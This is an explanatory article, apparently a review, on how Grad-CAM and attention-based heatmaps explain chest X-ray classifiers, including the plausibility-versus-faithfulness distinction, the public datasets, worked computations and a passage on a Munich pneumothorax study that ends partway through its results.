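# Attention maps and Grad-CAM as explanations of chest X-ray models: agreement with radiologists and robustness to changed inputs

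## Chest X-ray classifiers, heatmaps and how a heatmap is judged

A chest X-ray classifier is a computer model that takes a chest X-ray and gives a score between 0 and 1 for each finding on a fixed list, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. Developers often show these scores with a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the X-ray whose warm areas mark the regions that supposedly mattered most to the prediction.

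Two kinds of heatmap are the most common. Gradient-based saliency maps, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, measure how the model's score responds to changes in its inputs or internal features. Attention-based maps are built from the weights that one type of model, the transformer, uses to pass information between parts of the image. Researchers have tested both kinds on chest X-rays, but with measures that capture quite different things.

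### What goes in and what comes out

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical classifier. The model takes one X-ray at 320 by 320 pixels and gives a probability for each of 14 observations. Twelve are abnormalities, and the other two are "support devices" (tubes, lines, pacemakers) and "no finding". One X-ray can score high on several observations. If a patient has both a frontal and a side view, the model outputs the higher of the two probabilities for each observation.

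A chest X-ray usually measures about 2000 by 3000 pixels (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017, *ChestX-ray8*). The model receives a reduced version, with roughly one pixel for every sixty in the original.

The training labels come mostly from software that scans radiologists' reports. The labelling program of Irvin and colleagues searches a report for phrases that name an observation, classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain ("cannot exclude pneumothorax" counts as uncertain), and merges the mentions into one label per observation. Each label applies to the whole image and doesn't mark where the disease is, so training rewards a correct answer whichever pixels it came from. The model can therefore do as well in training by using a shortcut, a cue that merely accompanies the disease in the data, as by using the disease itself.

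The standard score for such a model is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC doesn't take into account which parts of the image the model relied on, so a model can have an excellent AUROC while relying on features unrelated to the finding.

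### Two kinds of model

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge, and its responses form a grid, called a feature map, that shows roughly where the pattern occurs. Later layers apply their own filters to the feature maps of earlier layers. They detect larger, more abstract patterns on progressively coarser grids, until a single cell covers a wide area of the chest. DenseNet-121 is the CNN that recurs in this literature, and Irvin and colleagues chose it after comparing it with three other designs.

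A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into square patches. The ViT in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, it computes, for each patch, an attention weight on every patch in the image, then updates the patch's numbers with a mixture in those proportions. The top of one lung can therefore affect the representation of the base of the other within a single layer, whereas a CNN needs many layers to combine such distant regions.

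Attention weights record how much each patch drew on each of the others, which makes them look like a ready-made explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that inherent interpretability "is a claim until proven otherwise", and that attention has to pass the same tests as any other method. Their paper is about language models, but its terms are now used well beyond them. Grad-CAM also works on vision transformers, so researchers can compare the two kinds of method on the same model.

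### What people want from a heatmap

The most modest use of a heatmap is to locate disease. Wollek and colleagues argue that radiologists can confirm or reject a finding most easily when they know where it is supposed to be. If the model gives only "pneumothorax, 0.9", they have to search the film. Wang and colleagues hoped their own heatmaps would help in a similar way, for example by showing a peak over the lower left lung alongside the label "atelectasis" (a partial collapse of the lung). For this purpose, how the model reached its answer hardly matters, as long as the highlighted area lies over the disease.

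An engineer or hospital auditing a model wants instead to learn which parts of the image the prediction depended on, whether or not those parts are sensible. A clinician with one patient's X-ray on the screen may want a warning that this prediction is wrong. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) treat a correct prediction whose heatmap highlights the wrong part of the image as "an immediate red flag". Heatmaps can warn of errors only if readers can see a difference between the maps for right and wrong predictions.

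A heatmap can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example, a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using this system would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of a possible mistake. Yet the highlights would contain no information about how the classifier works. An X-ray heatmap could similarly highlight the lungs for correct predictions and the shoulders for mistakes, which would alert users to errors but be useless to an auditor.

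### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. For an X-ray heatmap, plausibility is how well the map matches what a radiologist would mark, and faithfulness is how well it matches the parts of the image the model used.

Pneumothorax shows how far the two can separate. The word means air between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray it can be as little as a thin dark rim beyond the edge of the lung. Doctors often treat it by putting a tube into the chest to drain the air, so many of the pneumothorax X-rays in a hospital's archive also show a tube, and a tube is much easier to detect than a thin rim of air. A model can do well on such an archive by detecting tubes. (The Munich study in a later section found signs of this.)

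Suppose a model of this kind gives an X-ray a pneumothorax score of 0.95, and a faithful heatmap highlights the tube. A radiologist would have marked the dark rim instead, so they would find the map implausible. The map is still very useful, because it lets the radiologist discount the prediction.

Now suppose another method, applied to the same model and X-ray, highlights the rim. This map looks right and would score well against a radiologist's outline. But it conceals that the model may miss a pneumothorax in a patient without a tube, who is untreated and most needs the diagnosis. Durak and colleagues consider this the more worrying failure because nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by looking at it.

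A comparison with radiologists' marks therefore cannot show whether a heatmap is faithful. When agreement is poor, the model may have relied on the wrong region and the map may have shown this correctly, or the model may have relied on the right region and the map may have misplaced it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) make the same point about photographs in *RISE*. If a model recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a heatmap that includes the road is correct, but it scores lower when compared with a box around the car.

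Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be inputs on which the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it more productive to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than to keep proving that it is not perfectly faithful. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare the heatmap with it, so every test of faithfulness is indirect and relies on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations of language models, still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

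### Scoring a map against a radiologist's marks

The hit rate, also known as the pointing game, is one of two recurring measures of plausibility. It uses only the hottest point of the map. If that point lies inside the region the expert marked, the map scores a hit. The hit rate is the share of maps that score a hit.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares whole regions. The researcher picks a threshold and keeps only the part of the heatmap above it, called the hot region. IoU is the area that the hot region shares with the expert's region, divided by the total area the two cover. If the expert's region has 2,000 pixels, the hot region has 3,000, and they share 1,000, then together they cover 2,000 + 3,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 pixels. The IoU is 1,000 / 4,000 = 0.25, even though the hot region covers half of what the expert marked.

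The two measures can give very different results for the same map. If a nodule of 400 pixels lies inside a hot region of 10,000 pixels and the hottest point falls on the nodule, the map scores a hit, but its IoU is 0.04. Some papers also convert IoU into a "localization accuracy" by counting every case above a cut-off as correct. This accuracy means little without its cut-off. Wang and colleagues report theirs at seven cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7.

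The shape of the expert's mark also affects the IoU. A box around a long, thin pneumothorax includes a good deal of ordinary lung that an outline leaves out, so IoUs against boxes and outlines are not comparable.

### Two meanings of "perturbation"

Tests of faithfulness usually change something and watch what happens. Papers call two rather different procedures "perturbation".

One procedure tests whether the map ranked parts of the image correctly by removing them. The common version, the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, deletes the hottest pixels first and plots the model's probability for the finding against the fraction of the image removed. If the model relied on the hottest pixels, the probability drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. (Papers tend to write "AUC" both for this area, where low is good, and for the AUROC, where high is good.) The insertion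 test instead adds the hottest pixels first to a blank or blurred image, and a faster rise in probability indicates a better map.

Researchers can delete a region by painting it a constant grey or blurring it, but both methods have problems. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that blurring a small area may remove too little, because a good classifier can fill in the gap from its surroundings. Hard-edged patches, on the other hand, can introduce false evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. An X-ray with grey holes is also unlike anything in the model's training data, so a fall in probability may be due to the unusual image as well as the missing region.

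The other procedure changes the image slightly without removing any content, for instance by shifting the brightness of every pixel by the same amount, and checks whether the map stays nearly the same. Jacovi and Goldberg state the underlying assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A map that jumps from one lung to the other while the image and the prediction barely change is therefore suspect. If the small change flips the model's prediction, however, a faithful map may well have to move.

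A heatmap can be steady without showing what the model relied on. A map that marked the centre of the left lung on every X-ray would be perfectly steady, but it would do poorly in a deletion test whenever the model relied on something else. The reader therefore has to check which procedure was used behind a paper's statement that a map did well "under perturbation".

Researchers often measure how steady heatmaps are with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and averages the results. Identical images score 1, and images with no structure in common score around 0. SSIM can compare the heatmaps from before and after a change to the X-ray, or the heatmaps that two separately trained models produce for the same X-ray, as Wollek and colleagues did.

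### The X-ray collections

Four public datasets supply most of the images. CheXpert comes from Stanford Hospital, and ChestX-ray14 comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which first released a smaller version called ChestX-ray8. *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020) comes from two hospitals in Hanoi. SIIM-ACR is named after the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and the American College of Radiology, which ran a public competition on pneumothorax in 2019. *Crowdsourcing pneumothorax annotations using machine learning annotations* (Filice, Stein and colleagues, 2020) describes how its marks were made, and *SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax Segmentation Challenge* (Abedalla, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) gives its size.

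| Dataset | X-rays | Source of the labels | Expert marks of location | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,316 | Software reading reports; radiologists for 200 validation and 500 test studies | None in the original release | Irvin and colleagues |
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | Software reading reports | Boxes for eight findings, on 983 images | Wang and colleagues |
| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 | Radiologists | Boxes for 22 findings | Nguyen and colleagues |
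| SIIM-ACR | 15,252 | Radiologists, partly with the help of models | Outlines of pneumothorax | Abedalla and colleagues; Filice and colleagues |

Researchers could not compute a hit rate or an IoU on CheXpert until radiologists drew outlines on some of its images. In the NIH set, a radiologist received an image and the name of a disease and drew a box around that disease only. Each instance has a single box, so the data cannot be used to measure how much a second radiologist would have differed.

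In VinDr-CXR, three radiologists independently marked each of the 15,000 training images, and the release keeps their boxes separate, so their disagreements stay visible. For the 3,000 test images, two more experienced radiologists reviewed the three sets of marks and settled the differences. Nguyen and colleagues count only 58 training images and 18 test images with pneumothorax, so any pneumothorax result on VinDr-CXR is based on very few patients.

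SIIM-ACR has far more pneumothorax cases, marked with outlines instead of boxes. However, its X-rays are NIH X-rays with new marks, according to ITN's *SIIM and ACR Host Machine Learning Challenge for Pneumothorax Detection and Localization* (2019). Good results on both SIIM-ACR and ChestX-ray14 are therefore not independent confirmation from different hospitals. Filice and colleagues also tried having AI models propose annotations for humans to review, which sped up the work, so some of the expert marks may have begun as a model's suggestion.

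## How Grad-CAM and attention-based maps are computed

Grad-CAM starts from feature maps and attention-based maps start from attention weights, both of which the model produces anyway while processing an X-ray.

### Grad-CAM on a CNN

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method for CNNs trained on photographs. The user picks a class, such as pneumothorax, and a layer, usually the last convolutional one. The computer then does the following:

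1. It runs the image through the model and keeps the layer's feature maps and the class score z. (Here z is the raw number that the model converts into a probability in its final step.)
2. For every cell of every feature map, it computes the gradient of z, which is the rate at which z would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages these gradients over each feature map. Each map now has a single weight, which is positive if the pattern it detects raises the score.
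4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero.

Software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its features are the most abstract ones that still have a position in the image. When they used shallower layers, the maps located objects less accurately. However, the last layer's grid is coarse. The DenseNet-121 in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reduces a 320-by-320-pixel X-ray to a 10-by-10 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Grad-CAM maps look smooth because the grid is enlarged to the size of the X-ray, which adds no detail. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that their own 14-by-14 grids were too coarse for thin objects such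 as bicycles, and the same may be true for the thin rim of a small pneumothorax.

Step 4 discards negative values. On photographs, keeping them raised the share of wrongly located objects from about 60% to 75%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that negative cells tend to belong to other objects. But this result measures plausibility, because the maps were compared with boxes that people had drawn. On an X-ray, a negative cell is evidence against the finding, and the model used it to compute its score.

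### The class activation map is the score laid out in space

In some CNNs, DenseNet-121 among them, the steps after the last feature maps are very simple. The model averages each feature map over the grid, multiplies each average by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias b. With feature maps A1, A2 and so on, and weights w1, w2 and so on:

z = w1 × average(A1) + w2 × average(A2) + … + b

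An average is a sum divided by the number of cells, HW (height times width). The order of the additions makes no difference, so one can first combine the feature maps in each cell and only then add up the cells. The combined grid, M = w1 × A1 + w2 × A2 + …, is the class activation map, a method older than Grad-CAM. Its cells satisfy

sum of M over all cells = HW × (z − b)

A grid of 2 by 2 cells with two feature maps is enough to check this. A semicolon separates the rows:

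- A1 = [4, 0; 0, 0], with weight 0.5
- A2 = [1, 1; 1, 1], with weight −0.25
- bias b = 0.1

The top left cell of M is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.75, and the other three cells are each −0.25. The map is therefore [1.75, −0.25; −0.25, −0.25], which sums to 1.0. Both feature maps have an average of 1, so the score is z = 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. The sum of the map equals 4 × (0.35 − 0.1) = 1.0.

Grad-CAM gives the same picture on this model. Raising any cell of A1 by one unit raises the average of A1 by a quarter of a unit, and therefore z by 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. The gradient is the same in every cell, so averaging it in step 3 does not change it. The weights are 0.125 and −0.0625, and the weighted sum is the class activation map divided by four. Rescaling the colours removes the factor of four, and step 4 removes the negative cells. Chapagai and colleagues confirmed the match on eight NIH X-rays, where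 the largest discrepancy was about 0.000015 on maps that peaked at 31.25.

For these models, the map therefore cannot independently confirm the score. Chapagai and colleagues call it a spatial rearrangement of evidence that the score already summarises. A map that is strong overall only reflects a high score, so the map can add information only through the location of its warm areas.

The displayed map also omits negative values. In the example, it shows the 1.75 but not the three cells that sum to −0.75. If those three cells were zero, the map would look the same, but z would be 1.75 / 4 + 0.1, or about 0.54 instead of 0.35.

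The identity is exact for the cells of the grid, but each cell's value depends on a wide area of the X-ray around it, so the evidence may not lie directly under a hot cell. If a CNN has several layers after its feature maps instead of the simple ending, the map no longer adds up to the score, because the gradients describe only how the score responds to small changes around this particular image.

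### Self-attention and the class token

A vision transformer has no such ending, and its parts need a closer look before Grad-CAM can be applied to it. The list of numbers that represents a patch is called a token. In each layer, the model computes three shorter lists from every token: a query, a key and a value. A token's attention weights come from comparing its query with the keys of all tokens, and the mixture that updates it consists of their values. In matrix form, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, write it:

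A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query, and softmax turns each row of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. Row i of A therefore contains the weights that token i places on every token, including itself. A layer has several "heads" that do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, and so its own attention matrix. The layer then adds the result to the token's old content (the residual connection) and passes each token separately through a small network.

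Most ViTs add a class token, which does not correspond to any patch, to collect information from the patch tokens. The model in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) has 196 patches and so 197 tokens. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token.

### Grad-CAM on a ViT

Grad-CAM fails if it uses the final patch tokens as feature maps, with each position in the token vectors serving as one map. The classifier uses only the class token, so changing a final patch token cannot change the score, and every patch has a gradient of zero, as Chefer and colleagues point out. The feature maps have to come from an earlier point in the model, where the patches can still influence the class token.

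Researchers apply Grad-CAM at different points in a transformer. Chefer and colleagues use the attention matrices of the last layer. From each head's matrix, they take the class token's row, keep only the entries for the patches, and reshape them into a grid that serves as one feature map. Chung and colleagues do the same. Chapagai and colleagues use the patch tokens as they enter the last attention layer, which gives 768 feature maps on a 20 by 20 grid. Both procedures are called Grad-CAM, but they combine different quantities, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

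Neither has the exact relation to the score that the class activation map has. In the CNN above, the gradient was the same in every cell, but in a ViT it varies from patch to patch, partly because the class token places more weight on some patches than on others. Grad-CAM also loses this variation because it averages the gradients. For example, if a single feature map has the value 2 at both of two patches, and the gradients are 0.9 and 0.1, the average gradient is 0.5 and Grad-CAM scores both patches at 1.0. Multiplying patch by patch would give 1.8 and 0.2.

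### Last-layer attention and attention rollout

The simplest attention-based map needs no gradients. It is the class token's row of the last layer's attention matrix, averaged over the heads, with the class token's weight on itself removed and the remaining weights reshaped into a grid. The map shows which tokens contributed to the class token's final update.

Its weakness is that a token in the last layer no longer represents only its own patch, because every earlier layer has mixed in content from elsewhere. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixing back to the input. They average each layer's attention matrix over its heads and then average the result with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

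Â = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × I

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries a token's old content forward. Rollout is the product of these adjusted matrices, with the latest layer on the left. Each entry is the sum of the weights of all routes from an input patch to a final token, where a route's weight is the product of the weights along it.

A model with two layers, a class token and two patches shows what this does. The columns give the weight on the class token, on patch 1 and on patch 2:

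| Adjusted attention | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token's row | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, patch 1's row | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Layer 1, patch 2's row | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, class token's row | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The rollout for the class token mixes the three rows of layer 1 in the proportions 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3:

- weight on the class token: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.40
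- weight on patch 1: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.27
- weight on patch 2: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.33

The raw attention in layer 2, before averaging with the identity, was (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The last-layer map therefore gives patch 2 three times the weight of patch 1, while rollout makes the two nearly equal because the class token had already attended heavily to patch 1 in layer 1. The two attention-based maps can even rank the patches differently for the same model and image. If the raw row in layer 2 were (0.4, 0.24, 0.36), the last-layer map would still give patch 2 more weight, but rollout would give 0.30 to patch 1 and 0.25 to patch 2.

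Abnar and Zuidema tested their rollout method on a small six-layer language model that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured how much the model's confidence changed, and compared the resulting ranking of the words with the ranking by attention. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. Raw attention from the first layer, where little mixing has happened, reached 0.69. On a larger model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, they ranked the words by gradients instead, and the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for last-layer attention. Rollout may have done well on the first task partly because the task is easy, with one or two words deciding the answer.

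Rollout also simplifies the model by treating tokens as if they mixed only in proportion to their attention weights. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, argues that this leaves out the nonlinear steps, and that a token can receive high attention without being important for the class. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout only as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the tokens' contents change. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so a patch with a large attention weight is highlighted on the map even if its value is close to zero and it contributes almost nothing to the update.

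Attention rollout's main drawback for chest X-rays is that it doesn't use a class score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) contrasts it with Grad-CAM on this point, noting that rollout estimates what information reached the class token, regardless of which class scored highest. A model that checks for 14 findings therefore has only one rollout map per X-ray, and the map is the same for an enlarged heart as for a pneumothorax.

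### Adding gradients to attention

Gradients can make an attention-based map specific to a class. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) describe gradient attention rollout, which they credit to code by Jacob Gildenblat. The method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, keeps the positive values, averages over the heads and then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does.

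TMME is very similar. Its source is Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, who wanted a method that also works for models combining images and text. For an ordinary ViT it has three steps per layer:

1. Multiply every attention weight by its gradient for the chosen class. Set negative products to zero and average over the heads. Call the result Ā.
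2. Take the running relevance matrix R, which starts out as the identity matrix.
3. Replace R with R + Ā × R, and go on to the next layer.

The class token's row of the final R, without its first entry, is the heatmap.

The last layer of the small example shows the effect of the gradients. There, the class token's attention weights were 0.2 for patch 1 and 0.6 for patch 2. If the gradients for pneumothorax are 1.0 and −0.5, the products are 0.2 and −0.3, and only patch 1 is left after step 1, although patch 2 received three times as much attention. For a second finding with the same attention weights but gradients of −0.5 and 1.0, only patch 2 is left, with 0.6.

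The order of operations in step 1 also matters, because TMME sets negative products to zero before averaging the heads. If one head's product for a patch is 0.3 and another's is −0.2, TMME averages 0.3 and 0 to get 0.15, while averaging first would give 0.05. A patch can therefore appear warm even when a second head largely cancels the first. Wollek and colleagues, who used TMME on chest X-rays, merged the heads by taking either the mean or the minimum. The minimum is much stricter, since a patch stays warm only if its product is positive in every head.

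### Chefer's earlier relevance method

The same three researchers had published a different method a few months before, which is easy to confuse with TMME. Papers sometimes call the earlier method "the Chefer method", as Chung and colleagues do. It works backwards from the output using relevance propagation. The chosen class starts with a relevance of 1. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs according to how much each contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25.

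This rule causes problems at two places in a transformer. An attention layer multiplies two matrices that both depend on the image, and the basic rule assigns the full relevance to each, which doubles the total. At a residual connection, large contributions of opposite sign can nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 1,001 and −1,000 add up to 1, so dividing a relevance of 1 between them in proportion gives 1,001 and −1,000 again. These values have the correct total but are too large to be useful. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance at both places to keep it bounded.

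Relevance propagation gives every attention weight a relevance score. The relevance method multiplies this score by the gradient, drops the negative products, averages over the heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. TMME follows the same steps but uses the raw attention weight instead of the relevance score. Chefer and colleagues say this is the only difference between the two methods for a plain ViT, and it seems to have little effect there. In their deletion test on ImageNet photographs, which tracked accuracy, the relevance method scored 17.0 and TMME 17.3 (lower is better). TMME is much easier to program, because relevance propagation needs special code for every type of layer.

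TMME and Grad-CAM maps can look very different on the same ViT. Wollek and colleagues attribute the difference to depth, since Grad-CAM uses a single layer and TMME combines many. In their 2020 paper, Chefer and colleagues tried their relevance method on the last layer alone. On photographs with outlined objects, its average IoU fell only from 0.62 to 0.60, while Grad-CAM on that same layer reached 0.41, so depth can explain little of the gap between the two methods. A more likely cause is that Grad-CAM gives each head one averaged weight, whereas the relevance method weights every patch separately. Neither study tested this explanation on X-rays.

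### Where the two families overlap

The usual contrast between "gradient-based" and "attention-based" maps is less clean than it sounds, because several methods use both ingredients:

| Map | Uses attention weights | Uses gradients | Layers | Depends on the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on a CNN | No | Yes | One | Yes |
| Grad-CAM on ViT patch tokens | No | Yes | One | Yes |
| Grad-CAM on ViT attention heads | Yes | Yes | One | Yes |
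| Last-layer attention | Yes | No | One | No |
| Attention rollout | Yes | No | All | No |
| Gradient attention rollout | Yes | Yes | All | Yes |
| TMME | Yes | Yes | All | Yes |
| Chefer's relevance method | Through their relevance | Yes | All | Yes |

When a study finds that an attention-based map outperformed Grad-CAM, the reader needs to know which map it tested. TMME, like Grad-CAM, uses gradients, so a better result for TMME doesn't show that attention weights explain the model on their own.

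### Do attention weights explain anything?

Whether attention weights explain a model's predictions has been in dispute since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied language models that classified texts and answered questions. They first argued that if attention showed which words mattered, it should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients or the effect of leaving a word out. Attention agreed only weakly with these measures, although the measures agreed well with each other. Second, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of trained models, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and found that the predictions often hardly changed. They reasoned that if very different weights lead to the same answer, the original weights cannot be the reason for it.

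Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first argument and disputed the second. A model learns its attention weights together with all its other parts, so replacing them by hand produces a combination that no training run created. The search for alternative weights was also too easy, because the model reduces the weights for a film review, which averages 179 words in the data, to a single number that many sets of weights could produce. Most importantly, they argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second explanation does not refute the first.

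One test they also proposed was to force the weights to be equal and see whether the model got worse. For sorting news articles, the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could not have explained much there. For diagnosing diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In another test, they gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently, so the original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. On a similar task about anaemia, though, the deliberately different weights did as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931), which is the kind of case Jain and Wallace had in mind.

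Later work has not settled the debate. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) report in their survey, *Is Attention Explanation?*, that several groups confirmed the weak agreement with other measures. One group found that some models place much of their attention on punctuation, and another showed that part of a transformer's attention has no effect on its output. However, attention does seem to follow grammar, with particular heads linking verbs to their objects, although this describes a model in general and does not explain individual decisions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's position, and tests its own attention scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences from a legal case to see whether the prediction changes.

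Little of this evidence transfers directly to X-rays. The two founding papers drew their main conclusions from LSTMs, an older type of language model, with one layer of attention on top. A ViT has many layers with many heads each, and Bibal and colleagues note that few studies had looked at attention with several heads. They also repeat a warning from an earlier survey that answers for images may not hold for text, because people understand the two so differently. For the same reason, answers for text may not hold for X-rays.

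Raw attention is a poor guide to how a model's output changes when parts of the input are removed, and using gradients improves it. This part of the debate is uncontested and probably the most useful for heatmaps. Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that multiplying attention by its gradient ranked words better than attention alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). TMME applies the same multiplication in every layer of a ViT.

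## The Munich pneumothorax study: both kinds of map put to radiologists

In 2023, Wollek and colleagues, a team from two universities in Munich, compared TMME with Grad-CAM on one chest X-ray model, first by computation and then with three readers from a hospital radiology department. They concluded that TMME explains the model better and is more useful to radiologists. Their computations support the first claim fairly well, but the evidence for the second is weak.

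### The model and the X-rays

The team trained a ViT, already pretrained on photographs, to score five findings: pneumothorax, an enlarged heart, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air), fluid around the lung, and atelectasis. The 671,030 training X-rays came from CheXpert, ChestX-ray14, VinDr-CXR and MIMIC-CXR, another large public collection. About 40,000 of them are labeled pneumothorax. The team also trained a DenseNet-121 on the same images.

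The study tested both models on three datasets. On the 25,596 test images of ChestX-ray14, the ViT reached an AUROC of 0.95 for pneumothorax and the DenseNet-121 reached 0.83. On 7,500 images from VinDr-CXR, the two scored about the same (0.84 and 0.83), but only 43 of these images show a pneumothorax. On SIIM-ACR, the DenseNet-121 was slightly ahead, with 0.87 against 0.85. The ViT therefore classified pneumothorax well enough to be worth explaining.

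The SIIM-ACR figures may be too high, though, because these X-rays also belong to the NIH set, and a classifier can look better than it is on images it has already seen. *Deep Learning for Clinical Decision Support Systems in Chest Radiography* (Wollek, 2023), the first author's dissertation, reports that the SIIM-ACR organisers drew on all 5,302 ChestX-ray14 images labelled pneumothorax. About half of them (2,637) belong to the standard training portion, which the team used to train the ViT. The paper states that the team split all sets without patient overlap, but it doesn't describe how they kept the shared images apart. The comparison of heatmaps is less affected, because both methods explained the same model on the same images.

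### Removing the hottest and the coldest patches

In the positive perturbation test, a kind of deletion test, the team removed whole patches and generated new maps as they went. On SIIM-ACR, the area under the curve of the ViT's confidence in pneumothorax was 0.04 for TMME and 0.12 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). If confidence fell in a straight line from 1, these areas would mean that it reached zero after the team removed about 16 of the 196 patches with TMME and about 47 with Grad-CAM.

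Chefer and colleagues blacked out the removed patches in their version of this test. But once most of an X-ray is black, a model's output is more or less random, so the end of the curve is meaningless. Wollek and colleagues instead replaced the patches with ones from an image in which the ViT had zero confidence of pneumothorax. As they replaced more patches, the X-ray looked more like that other image, so the confidence would end at zero whichever map set the order of replacement.

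This solves one problem but introduces a smaller one, because a patch from another image may contain a piece of normal lung edge. That is evidence against pneumothorax, so the confidence can fall because of the inserted patch as well as the removed region. The team used the same fillings for both maps, so their ranking is probably sound, but the absolute scores are hard to compare with deletion scores from other papers.

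The negative perturbation test first removes the patches that the map rates least important. If the map is good, the model's confidence stays high until many patches are gone, so a larger area under the confidence curve is better. On SIIM-ACR, TMME scored 0.67 and Grad-CAM 0.37. Some of the patches that Grad-CAM rated unimportant evidently mattered a lot to the prediction.

The two tests together also allow a comparison with chance, which the paper doesn't make. If the patches were ranked at random, the average area would be the same in both tests. The gap between the areas was 0.63 for TMME and 0.25 for Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM's ranking did contain information about the model, though much less than TMME's.

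### Random masks and the expert's outline

To measure sensitivity-n, the researcher hides n patches at random, rather than in the order of the map's ranking, adds up the heat that the map assigns to them, and records how far the model's confidence falls. Over many such masks, the hidden heat should correlate with the fall in confidence if the map is faithful. The Munich team used 200 masks for each value of n, from 1 to half of all patches, and took the area under the curve of correlation against n.

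TMME scored 14 on SIIM-ACR and Grad-CAM scored 6. The horizontal axis runs to 98 patches, so a perfect correlation throughout would score about 97. The average correlation was therefore weak for both methods, at roughly 0.14 for TMME and 0.06 for Grad-CAM. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong, because a random mask hides scattered bits of the whole chest, and the model's output may hardly change if most of the relevant region is still visible. The scores also varied a lot between X-rays, with a standard deviation of 11 for TMME.

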